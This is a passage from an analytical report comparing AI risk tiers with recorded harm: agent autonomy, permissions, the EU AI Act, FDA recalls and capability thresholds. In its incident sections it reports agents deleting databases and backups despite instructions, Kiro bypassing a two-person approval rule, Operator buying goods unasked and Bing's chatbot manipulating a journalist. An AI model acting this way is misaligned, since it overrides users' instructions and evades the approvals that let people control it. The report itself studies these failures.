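The raw shares are percentages of published records, not of tasks, so they are not incident rates. Publishing 59 more harmless demonstrations involving fully autonomous agents would halve that tier's share to 27% without making any agent safer.

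The raw shares of records with real harm mostly reflect where the records came from. Attacks and failures in the field usually involve harm, which is often why anyone noticed them, while flaws that researchers find and report almost never do. Field records made up 8% of the records on assistants and on approval-gated agents, compared with 31% for semi-autonomous agents and 56% for fully autonomous ones. These percentages are close to the shares with real harm.

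Direct standardisation can give all four tiers the same mix of sources. The weights in the table are the numbers of each kind of event in the full registry, and they add up to 487. For assistants, the calculation is:

(110 × 2/3 + 92 × 4/4 + 199 × 1/57 + 86 × 0/19) / 487 = 35%

The standardised shares in the table are this report's own calculation from the registry's published counts. Kumar and colleagues do not report them. Standardising reduces the gap between assistants and fully autonomous agents from 46 percentage points to 8, and semi-autonomous agents now have the lowest share. Kumar and colleagues made the same adjustment for the full registry, which also covers physical machines and events in which the AI was the target. They got 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, in the order of the table's columns.

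Neither version is reliable enough to rank the tiers, because the approval-gated figure depends almost entirely on two records, one of an attack and one of a failure without an attacker. If the attack had done no harm, the standardised share would have been 19% instead of 41%.

The adjustment may also remove a real effect of autonomy, because it attributes every difference in the mix of sources to reporting. If approval steps stopped most mistakes before they hurt anyone, few harmful events involving agents with those steps would become public, and most records on these agents would be researchers' reports and demonstrations. The registry shows this pattern, but it would look much the same if researchers preferred to test such products.

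The registry depends heavily on a few sources. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved real harm. Excluding those records raises the share with real harm from 24% to 31%. A second person checked every label but could see the first person's choices, so there is no independent measure of how consistent the labels are.

Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could affect the records they collected and how they labelled them. Alarming figures would benefit the company, but the researchers argue against the alarming reading and say that the registry can't be used to estimate the risk of deploying an agent.

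### How autonomy changes the harm

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC's repository, excluding laboratory findings and cases without an actual failure or harm. They coded 453 as low autonomy, meaning a person took part in each step, and 242 as high autonomy, meaning the agent took the lead while the person only delegated, approved or observed.

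Wang and colleagues sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, such as an agent going beyond its task or a user being unable to stop it. All 12 occurred at both levels of autonomy. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they developed the categories from the same incidents, most of which were low autonomy. With categories this broad and hundreds of incidents at each level, an empty category would be surprising.

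Some types of failure do appear more often at some levels of autonomy than at others. The table shows six of the 12 types, and an incident can count under more than one.

| Kind of failure | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes beyond the task | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| Nobody notices the error in time | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| User comes to depend on the agent | 49 (11%) | 5 (2%) |
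| Nobody can undo or correct the harm | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |
| Agent extends authority granted for another purpose | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
| User sees the problem but has no time to stop it | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |

Agents went beyond their task in the same share of incidents at both levels of autonomy, but people much more often had no time to intervene when autonomy was high. That difference is partly due to the definitions, because a high-autonomy agent is one that acts for stretches without a person involved. Wang and colleagues warn that the counts reflect what people reported, not how often each failure happens in use.

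Two cases show how autonomy can limit a user's chance to prevent harm. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a journalist during a two-hour conversation and urged him to leave his wife, even as he tried to return it to ordinary search. He could close the window at any time, and nothing outside the conversation had changed. The founder who used Replit's agent could not stop it from deleting his database because he learned of the deletion only after it was complete.

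Autonomous agents can also harm people who have no connection with them or their users. One agent was testing what it could do with a gym's booking system when it removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore the member's place.

Wang and colleagues conclude that greater autonomy makes harm more far-reaching and harder to reverse. This holds better for an agent's actions than for harm in general. In February 2024, a 14-year-old boy died by suicide after growing attached to a Character.AI companion chatbot over ten months, and a lawsuit alleges that the chatbot fuelled the attachment. The chatbot counts as low-autonomy because the boy took part in every exchange, so a scale that measured only autonomy would rank it below an agent that can delete a folder of photographs.

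The incidents run from 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones are recent. Some of the contrast may therefore also reflect differences between older and newer systems, or changes in what journalists found interesting.

The study also shows that the labels are unstable. Feng and colleagues put OpenAI's Operator at level two, where user and agent work closely together. But when a journalist asked Operator to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31 without asking him. Wang and colleagues coded that incident as high autonomy, so the product's assigned level would have been a poor guide to this purchase.

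### Supervision in everyday use

Incident records leave out work in which nothing goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers some of this work with a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents built on the company's models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. Anthropic had its model Claude score each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and averaged the scores within each group of similar calls.

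Most groups scored low for risk, while autonomy varied more widely. Few scored high for both. Automated checks that a computer system was running properly averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Anthropic chose these examples because they were extreme on one scale, so they show that one score can be high without the other, but not how the two vary together.

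About 80% of the calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls in the sample, appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, so the category must include many harmless actions.

Claude estimated all these figures. When Anthropic's staff checked some of them, they found that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the true share with a human in the loop is probably below 73%. Claude also couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones, and Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest were security tests. Most importantly, the risk scores are judgements of what could go wrong with an action, and nobody followed up to see whether any harm occurred.

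The findings on supervision come from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions. New users let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

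Anthropic infers that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch for problems, so it opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action. The rise in interruptions suggests that these users are still paying attention, but the data don't show whether they intervene in time. According to Wang and colleagues, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS in about nine seconds, so watching would have been little use there.

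Supervision was also less common on harder tasks, with some form of human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. If a later study finds more harm where people supervise less, the difficulty of the tasks could be part of the reason.

The median turn in Claude Code, meaning the time the agent works alone, stayed at about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Because this growth was steady across model releases, Anthropic concludes that better models were not the only cause. This is some evidence that autonomy in practice doesn't depend only on capability.

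Use is also growing quickly. According to a later analysis by Anthropic, the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity more than doubled after late 2025. Rising incident counts would therefore be weak evidence of rising risk.

### Teams of agents

Most autonomy scales describe what a person does, not how many agents share the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams whose members all ran on the same model. In its software experiments, a project manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents.

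One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. The researchers set these goals so that no program could meet both, which forced the agents to choose between safety and cost. The other software task was to build a news recommender that limits misinformation while attracting views, and no recommender could fully do both.

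The table shows how many percentage points the team's average safety score fell below the single agent's. In the first task, the score is the share of sepsis cases caught, and in the second, it is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Claude model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
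| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12 to 17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12 to 17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer who tested a team on one task would therefore have learned little about how it would do on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was harmful or try to fix it. In the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average across the models. Controlling for those three behaviours reduced the difference to four points.

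That analysis may overstate the effect. The researchers used a language model to identify the three behaviours in the agents' transcripts, and they told it beforehand how each run had turned out. The model had to support every label with a quotation, which reduces the risk of hindsight bias but doesn't eliminate it. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

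The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one agent responsible for meeting them, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to about the level of single agents. Having agents review each other's work or giving them a group chat did not reliably help.

In every run, a person set the task and left the agents to finish it. A scale based on the human's role would therefore put the single agent and the team at the same level, even though their safety scores differed by as much as 59 points. The experiments show that two systems with equal autonomy can behave very differently, but they involved no real patients and only Claude models, so they can't show how often teams cause harm in real use.

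### Permissions and reversibility

How much damage an agent can do should depend more on its permissions than on how long it works alone. An agent that can only read a database can't delete it, even if nobody checks on it for a week. Autonomy mainly affects the chance that someone catches a mistake.

Five incidents that Wang and colleagues describe fit this reasoning. All five are high autonomy in their coding.

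| Agent and task | Access it had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Operator, finding cheap eggs | The user's payment card | An unwanted purchase of about $31 |
| An OpenClaw agent with access to a Gmail inbox | Permission to delete messages | More than 200 emails permanently deleted |
| Google's Antigravity, clearing one project's temporary files | Commands that bypass the recycle bin | A whole drive partition deleted, with most of it unrecoverable |
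| A Cursor agent, doing routine work for PocketOS | A digital key meant for managing web domains that also allowed deletion of live data | The production database and its backups deleted |
| Amazon's Kiro, fixing a bug | An engineer's elevated permissions | A cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours |

The autonomy label is the same in every row, so it can't explain why one incident cost $31 and another cut off customers for half a day. The agents' access explains much more of the difference. Amazon normally required two people to approve changes to live systems, but Kiro bypassed the rule because it had inherited the engineer's permissions.

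Permissions also differ from instructions. Replit's customer had told the agent not to change anything, but the agent was still technically able to. Wang and colleagues point out that a prohibition written in a prompt is just another instruction for the agent to weigh against the others. Removing the agent's access to the live database would have prevented the deletion even if the agent had ignored the instruction.

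Whether an action can be reversed depends on the agent's surroundings as well as on the agent. A company can recover deleted data if it keeps a backup that the agent can't reach, but it could lose the data permanently if the agent can delete the backup too. A classification based on reversibility would therefore have to describe each installation, since the same product could be low risk in one company and high risk in another.

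These cases suggest, but can't prove, that permissions predict severity better than autonomy does. They became public because something went wrong, and nobody has counted the agents with equally broad access that did no damage. More autonomous agents probably also tend to have broader access, because a user who leaves an agent to work overnight has to give it whatever access the job may need. Permissions would also poorly predict harm from companion chatbots, which need access only to the conversation.

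Existing records aren't detailed enough to answer the question. In the Agent Incident Registry, the level of tool access is unknown for all 487 events, and too few sources describe reversibility or financial loss to analyze either. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC don't record whether anyone could undo the outcome. A proper test would check whether, among incidents at the same level of autonomy, agents with broader permissions caused more severe harm. Investigators would need to record what each agent had permission to do and whether a usable backup existed, which the company running the agent can often find in its own logs.

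## Do legal lists of high-risk uses match where harm occurs?

Legal lists of high-risk uses miss most recorded AI incidents. In a mapping by the MIT AI Risk Repository, about 31% of incidents involved uses that the EU AI Act bans or treats as high-risk. Such uses seem to make up a similar share of AI products. Lists match harm better in medicine, where US regulators have long sorted devices by the risk of their use. Manufacturers recall devices in the highest class almost three times as often as other devices, although very few devices are in that class.

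### How the EU AI Act sorts uses

The Act does not cover research and prototyping before a system's release, or systems built only for military, defence or national security purposes, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*. A company can place any other system by working through five steps:

1. If Article 5 bans the use, nobody may sell or use the system for it. Social scoring is one example, and inferring employees' emotions at work is generally another.
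2. If the system is a product covered by the safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, it is high-risk when the product needs an outside safety assessment. Annex I covers toys, lifts and medical devices, among others.
3. If the system's intended purpose is in Annex III, it is also high-risk, unless the provider can claim an exemption. The annex has eight fields: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.
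4. If the system talks to people or generates synthetic media, the company must disclose this. A high-risk system can have these transparency duties too.
5. If none of these applies, the Act only encourages voluntary codes of conduct.

General-purpose models have separate rules, which depend partly on training compute.

The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments to the EU AI Act, changed the dates when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk systems.

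| Category | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original eight bans | February 2025 |
| New ban on AI for sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026, with extra time until 2 December for older generators to mark their output |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk products in Annex I | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

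Because of the delay, the high-risk duties can't yet have prevented any incidents, so today's incident record is a fairer test of the list than later records will be. However, other laws on discrimination, privacy and product safety already cover many of the same uses.

Legislators drew up the categories from the top down, using what *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) calls an abstract risk assessment. The Commission can add a use to Annex III if it is at least as risky as those already listed, but only within the eight existing fields. Adding a field, such as companionship, would require new legislation.

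### Texas and South Korea

Texas has a short list of bans and no high-risk tier. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans systems that a company intends to use for purposes such as unlawful discrimination or encouraging self-harm. It also bans systems intended solely to produce child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, also in force since January 2026, is closer to the EU's. It defines "high-impact" AI by field, including energy, drinking water, health care, transport, hiring and lending. Companies in these fields must manage risks, explain results and provide human supervision. The act has no category of banned uses. The government has promised not to fine anyone for at least a year.

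The table compares how the three acts would treat the same products. Other laws, including criminal laws on sexual images, may also apply.

| Product | EU | Texas | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that ranks job applicants | High-risk | Banned if meant to discriminate unlawfully | High-impact |
| General chatbot that encourages self-harm | Usually transparency duties only | Banned if the company intended this | Transparency duties |
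| App for making sexual deepfakes | Banned | Banned if this is its sole intent | Transparency duties |

The Texas act would cover a chatbot built to encourage suicide but not one that does so because of poor training. A rule based on intent can identify who is to blame but will predict little of the harm that companies cause by accident.

### Where recorded incidents fall

A language model classed 5% of the incidents in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* as prohibited and 26% as high-risk, leaving 69% in neither category. In an earlier version, the shares were 3% prohibited and 35% high-risk.

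New incidents alone probably don't explain the fall in the high-risk share from 35% to 26%. The tracker grew from roughly 1,200 incidents to about 1,600, but the number labelled high-risk barely changed, from about 425 to about 415. The model has therefore probably relabelled some older cases. This makes the exact shares unreliable, but in both versions most incidents fall outside the strict categories.

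A list that predicts harm should cover a larger share of incidents than of AI uses. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) classed almost three in ten of 641 AI use cases as high-risk and found about one in ten unclear. In the institute's *Risky Business Safe Bets*, 48% of the 559 startups that researchers could classify were low-risk, about a quarter had transparency duties, and roughly a quarter fell into stricter categories. High-risk uses thus make up about 25% to 30% of products and 26% to 35% of incidents, little more than a random selection of uses would cover.

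This comparison is probably unfair to the list, because it counts products instead of measuring how much people use them. One general chatbot can have more users than thousands of hiring tools combined. If unlisted products account for most AI use, listed uses could have a much higher incident rate. Harm from listed uses is also harder to notice, since a rejected job applicant may never learn that software made the decision.

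Fraud also lowers the share of incidents that the list covers. In the earlier version of the tracker, 329 incidents involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Without them, at most 52% of the rest fall in banned or high-risk uses, compared with 38% of all incidents. Leaving them out is reasonable if the question is what a regulator could prevent by listing more uses, because scammers who already ignore criminal law won't comply with risk assessment requirements.

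In *The Atlas of AI Incidents in Mobile Computing* (2024), two compliance experts classified 54 uses of AI on mobile devices, all drawn from real incidents. They agreed 90% of the time and put 29 uses in the low-risk category, 16 in high-risk and nine in unacceptable. The high-risk and unacceptable categories together make up 46% of the uses, a higher share than in the MIT data. But the study counts each use once, regardless of how many incidents it caused, so it doesn't settle whether the legal categories match where harm occurs.

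*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) grouped 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents and used a language model to assign each an EU risk level. On a test set, the model's levels matched experts' labels only 54% of the time. The dataset's size doesn't make up for this error rate, because the mistakes may all lean towards the same category.

None of these figures shows whether incidents in listed uses are more severe than other incidents. This matters because legislators chose the uses partly for how badly people could be harmed. A list could cover only a third of incidents but most of the serious ones.

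### One kind of system, several kinds of harm

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a CSET report, explains why the setting matters. Hoffmann studied more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database and identified six ways AI systems lead to harm. Three are intentional: harmful design, misuse and attacks on the system. The other three are failures of the AI, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a system works as intended but does damage because of where people use it.

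Ranking algorithms, which decide what appears at the top of a list, have caused harm in four of these ways:

- **Design:** Online marketplaces including Coupang and Amazon India allegedly rigged their rankings to favour their own products.
- **Misuse:** Antisemitic groups labelled pictures of portable ovens "Jewish baby stroller", and Google's image search then showed them to people who entered that phrase.
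- **AI failure:** LinkedIn's search apparently favoured men's profiles over women's.
- **Integration:** Amazon's search ranked products with vaccine misinformation above accurate ones.

Of the four cases, only the LinkedIn one comes close to a use listed in Annex III, which covers recruitment. Classifying the cases by technology would group all four together, while classifying them by use separates them but leaves three in the lighter tiers.

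The next table shows where other cases that Hoffmann describes would fall in the EU's categories if a company or agency were using each system in the EU now. The placements are illustrative.

| System | Harm | Likely EU category |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, which predicts reoffending | Wrongly rated black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones | High-risk |
| Arkansas's algorithm for home-care hours | Wrong calculations for more than 19% of beneficiaries | High-risk |
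| Voice check for cheating in English tests | Britain cancelled thousands of visas | Probably high-risk |
| ShotSpotter, which detects gunfire | Slower police responses to emergency calls in Chicago | High-risk if it counts as emergency dispatch |
| Starbucks' shift-scheduling tool | Unpredictable hours and pay | Unclear |
| ElevenLabs' voice generator | Hateful impersonations of celebrities | Transparency duties |
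| "Nudify" apps | Sexual images of people without their consent | Banned since 2 December 2026 |

Hoffmann chose these cases to illustrate the mechanisms, so the number of cases in each category doesn't show how common that category is. The list fits best where an institution makes a decision about one person, such as a decision about a criminal sentence or a benefit. It fits less well where harm reaches people the system wasn't assessing, or where it depends on what a user decides to do.

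Listing a use as high-risk also doesn't determine which safeguard will work. The voice check flagged 97% of test recordings over three years, and the human reviewers still classified more than half of those tests as invalid. Requiring human review would have changed nothing, because the testing company already used two reviewers.

Hoffmann also labelled a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failures contributed to 89, more than any other mechanism. In 48 cases, nobody could tell whether a user had misused an ordinary model or a developer had built a harmful one. Hoffmann concludes that context and governance determine the risk of harm more than a model's capability does. The cases support this judgement, but the report doesn't measure a correlation, and news coverage favours striking events over slow ones.

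### Consumer chatbots

Chatbots made for everyday conversation can also do serious harm. According to TechRound, the AI Incident Database lists 37 incidents from 2025 involving violent or unsafe content, including some in which chatbots gave dangerous advice about self-harm.

No field in Annex III covers a general conversation, even one about suicide. The Act classifies a system by the purpose its provider gives it, not by what users do with it, so a chatbot could be high-risk as a medical device if its provider intended it to diagnose or treat people. Two of the Act's bans come closer to covering general conversations. One covers purposeful manipulation that causes significant harm, and the other covers exploiting people's vulnerabilities, including their age. A regulator might apply the second to a chatbot that worsened a teenager's distress, but would have to show that the chatbot exploited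 the teenager's age and distorted their behaviour.

Some legislators have written separate rules. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. The law defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to sustain a relationship and meet a user's social needs. It can therefore apply to a product that a list of intended purposes would miss because its maker never advertised it as a companion.

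A list of purposes also covers children poorly, because they use products made for everyone. Annex III has no entry for systems that many children use. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collects 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which someone under 18 plausibly came to harm or faced a credible risk of it.

### Sexualised deepfakes

Image generators have existed since about 2017, and Hoffmann reports that incidents involving pornographic content surged as "nudify" apps became more widely available. When the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, it mainly required deepfakes to be labeled. A label may stop viewers from being deceived, but it does little for a woman whose classmates are sharing a fake nude picture of her.

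The Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The European Commission counts it as the ninth prohibition and gives nudification apps as an example. The ban took effect more than two years after the Act did, and after years of recorded harm.

The ban will also make the EU's categories look more accurate in hindsight. Someone classifying old incidents today would move many deepfake cases from the transparency tier to the prohibited one, even though the original list of prohibited uses didn't include them. A fair test would use the categories in force when each incident happened.

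### Medical devices by class

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, with stricter controls for each higher class. Tongue depressors are in Class I, powered wheelchairs in Class II and implantable pacemakers in Class III. Most Class II devices need 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence that they are safe and effective.

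*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) tracks every device that came to market by either route from 2008 to 2017. Most of the devices did not involve AI. Recalls also have classes, but in the opposite order, with Class I the most serious.

| Route | Devices | Recalled | Had a Class I recall | Estimated chance of recall within nine years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | 28,246 | 3,012 (10.7%) | 216 (0.8%) | 12.6% |
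| Premarket approval | 310 | 84 (27.1%) | 16 (5.2%) | 32.0% |

After accounting for time on the market and medical specialty, devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall rate of other devices (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 3.4). For Class I recalls, the ratio was 7.3 (4.4 to 12.1). Many earlier studies reached the opposite conclusion because they looked only at recalled devices, 97% of which had 510(k) clearance. Almost all devices have this clearance, so that percentage mostly reflected how common they are.

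This is good evidence that classes based on use can rank danger correctly, even when the strictest class has to pass the hardest tests. Part of the gap may come from closer monitoring, since the FDA more often requires studies of high-risk devices after approval. Recalls also include products that a company removed or corrected without anyone being hurt.

The classes are much worse at identifying which devices will fail. If we treat recalled devices as harmful, the two routes have an AUC of 0.51, barely better than chance. The top tier has a high recall rate but contains just 84 of the 3,096 recalled devices.

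A device's medical specialty also predicted recalls. Radiology devices had 1.57 times the recall rate of orthopaedic devices, and physical medicine devices had 0.23 times that rate, a nearly sevenfold difference between the two.

Recalls are harder to predict within the top risk class. According to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, Mooghali and colleagues studied 193 high-risk therapeutic devices and found that most features known before approval were not significantly associated with later recalls.

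### Recalls of AI devices

Recall data can't yet show whether the classes work for AI devices, because nearly all of them reached the market through the same route, 510(k) clearance. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 42 of the 877 with 510(k) clearance, one of the two with premarket approval, and none of the 22 that came through De Novo, a route for new kinds of device. Zero recalls among 22 devices is consistent with a true recall rate as high as 15%.

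Clinical testing and hardware vary more. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same 903 devices.

| Feature | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

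Devices without a clinical study had three times the raw recall rate of devices with one, but most of that difference disappeared when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other features. For a typical radiology device that combines software and hardware and has no safety problems on record, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely. Hardware had a clearer effect. Devices that included it had about 4.5 times the recall rate (1.9 to 10.7), so some recalls may have had little to do with the AI.

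*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found a stronger link. Of 950 AI devices, 60 had recalls, and devices without clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of one (1.6 to 4.7). The researchers adjusted for specialty, clearance year and type of company but not for hardware, which may explain the larger result. Publicly traded manufacturers had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. That could reflect pressure to launch quickly, as the researchers suggest, or wider use of those companies' products.

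Software design seems to cause a larger share of recalls for AI medical devices than for other devices. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) found in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* that it caused 42% of 162 AI device recalls, compared with 7% of recalls among other 510(k) devices.

Injury data are limited. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counts 489 adverse events across 36 devices, made up of 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. The reports don't include the number of patients the devices served, so they can't be used to calculate an injury rate.

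### Arguments for and against listing uses

The main argument for listing high-risk uses is that the severity of an error depends on what is at stake. Misreading one document in a hundred is a serious problem in a benefits office but only a nuisance in a photo archive. Lists also let a company know its duties before launch, and they direct attention to people who can't easily protect themselves, such as defendants and benefit claimants. Medical device recalls support the point about severity, since devices whose failure could kill someone had more of the most serious recalls.

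Lists also lag behind technology, as they did with sexual deepfakes. Broader categories would reduce the lag but cover more harmless products. A category as broad as "employment" could cover both a tool that rejects applicants and one that books meeting rooms, which is why Annex III names particular tasks within each field.

General-purpose systems are harder to classify by use because they have no single use. The AI Act partly addresses this for businesses. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants takes on the duties of a high-risk provider. But someone at home who asks the same chatbot about chest pain doesn't trigger those duties, because the Act doesn't regulate personal use. The chatbot's provider would have them only if it had intended the chatbot for a high-risk purpose.

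## Do more capable models cause more harm?

More capable models should make fewer ordinary mistakes, but they can do more damage if someone misuses them or they malfunction, so a higher capability tier can mean either more harm or less. In a 2025 trial, novices in a real biology laboratory gained no significant advantage from the leading AI models of the time. British officials have linked a recent rise in AI-assisted hacking to cheap models and resold access. Neither finding refutes the use of capability tiers, because the tiers mainly concern disasters too rare for such evidence to capture.

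### How developers set capability tiers

A developer sets a capability threshold by naming a dangerous ability. It then tests each new model for that ability and adds safeguards if the model has it or the tests can't rule it out. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four such thresholds.

| Threshold | What would cross it | Anthropic's planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significant help for people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, in making and using weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Filters on requests and answers, exemptions for trusted users, and security against theft of the model |
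| New chemical or biological weapons | Ability to replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to design a weapon as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses, and advice to policymakers on early detection |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausible ability to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Regular reports on the systems' abilities, tendencies and monitoring |
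| Automated research | Ability to replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is probably due to AI | Much stronger security, and logs of all critical AI development |

Besides skill, the threshold for misaligned AI requires that people rely heavily on the system and that it have extensive access to sensitive assets. A model could therefore cross the threshold when a company gives it new permissions, even if its test scores stay the same.

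OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds work similarly, and Google DeepMind has called its thresholds "critical capability levels" since 2024. But the companies don't all track the same dangers. OpenAI has a threshold for cyberattack and Anthropic does not, although Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives the risk of misuse in areas like cybersecurity as the reason for Fable's safeguards.

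Placing a model in a tier also takes judgement. Anthropic dropped its prespecified tests in October 2024, partly because its most accurate tests kept changing, and began to rely on arguments that a model is far enough below a threshold. In February 2026 it acknowledged that ruling out that a model had reached one of its AI research thresholds was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

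Outsiders can reach different conclusions from the same evidence. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agreed with Anthropic that its November model had not crossed the threshold for new biological weapons, but disagreed about automated research. It cited the evaluator METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and perhaps as much as three. Anthropic's threshold requires overall progress to double, so faster research would not count if it only offset a slowdown from other causes.

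The thresholds also change over time. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, and most of the updates changed at least one threshold. Anyone comparing tiers with later harm would need to sort older and newer models by the same definitions.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A capability threshold sets what a model can do before extra safeguards apply, while a risk threshold sets how much harm people will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that a model must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a set amount of damage. Other industries already use such limits. Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours.

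The protection a model needs depends on how many groups are trying to misuse it, as well as on its capability. Suppose that 20 groups a year try to build a biological weapon, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and that a government will accept an increase of no more than 2 in 10,000 in the yearly risk of a successful attack. A model that triples each group's chances would add 4 in 10,000, so its safeguards must keep it from at least half of the groups. If 200 groups were trying, the safeguards on the same model would have to keep it from at least 95% of them.

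Risk thresholds are more principled, but Koessler and colleagues argue that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to decide a release alone. They recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would exceed that level, and base decisions mostly on those capabilities. Setting the acceptable level first makes it harder for a company to build a model and then declare its risk acceptable. Companies would still have an incentive to produce low risk estimates, which the paper lists among the drawbacks of risk thresholds.

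Koessler and colleagues also consider capability a better proxy for risk than training compute. Their causal argument is reasonable, but they did not test it against records of harm.

### Fewer mistakes, worse disasters

Better models could reduce everyday harm while increasing expected harm overall, as a simple example shows. The figures are invented and cover one year of use.

| | Older model | Newer model |
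|---|---|---|
| Cost of ordinary mistakes | $1 million | $500,000 |
| Chance of a disaster costing $1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected cost of disasters | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Total expected cost | $1.1 million | $1.5 million |

In 999 years out of 1,000, the newer model would appear to have halved the harm. Its expected cost is nevertheless 36% higher.

There is some evidence for the first effect. AI failures were the most common mechanism in Hoffmann's sample of incidents, and greater ability should reduce them. Mengesha and colleagues' estimates also suggest that chatbots now respond badly to a smaller share of conversations about suicide or self-harm. However, developers may have improved the safety training as well as the models' general ability, so greater ability may not explain all of the improvement. The total number of bad responses still rose, because there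 were many more such conversations. If better models attract more users, total harm can rise even as the average conversation becomes safer.

Capability did not consistently predict safety in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments with teams of agents. The main incident databases can't establish whether more capable models cause more harm, because they often don't identify the model involved and don't record how much each model is used.

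### A laboratory trial with novices

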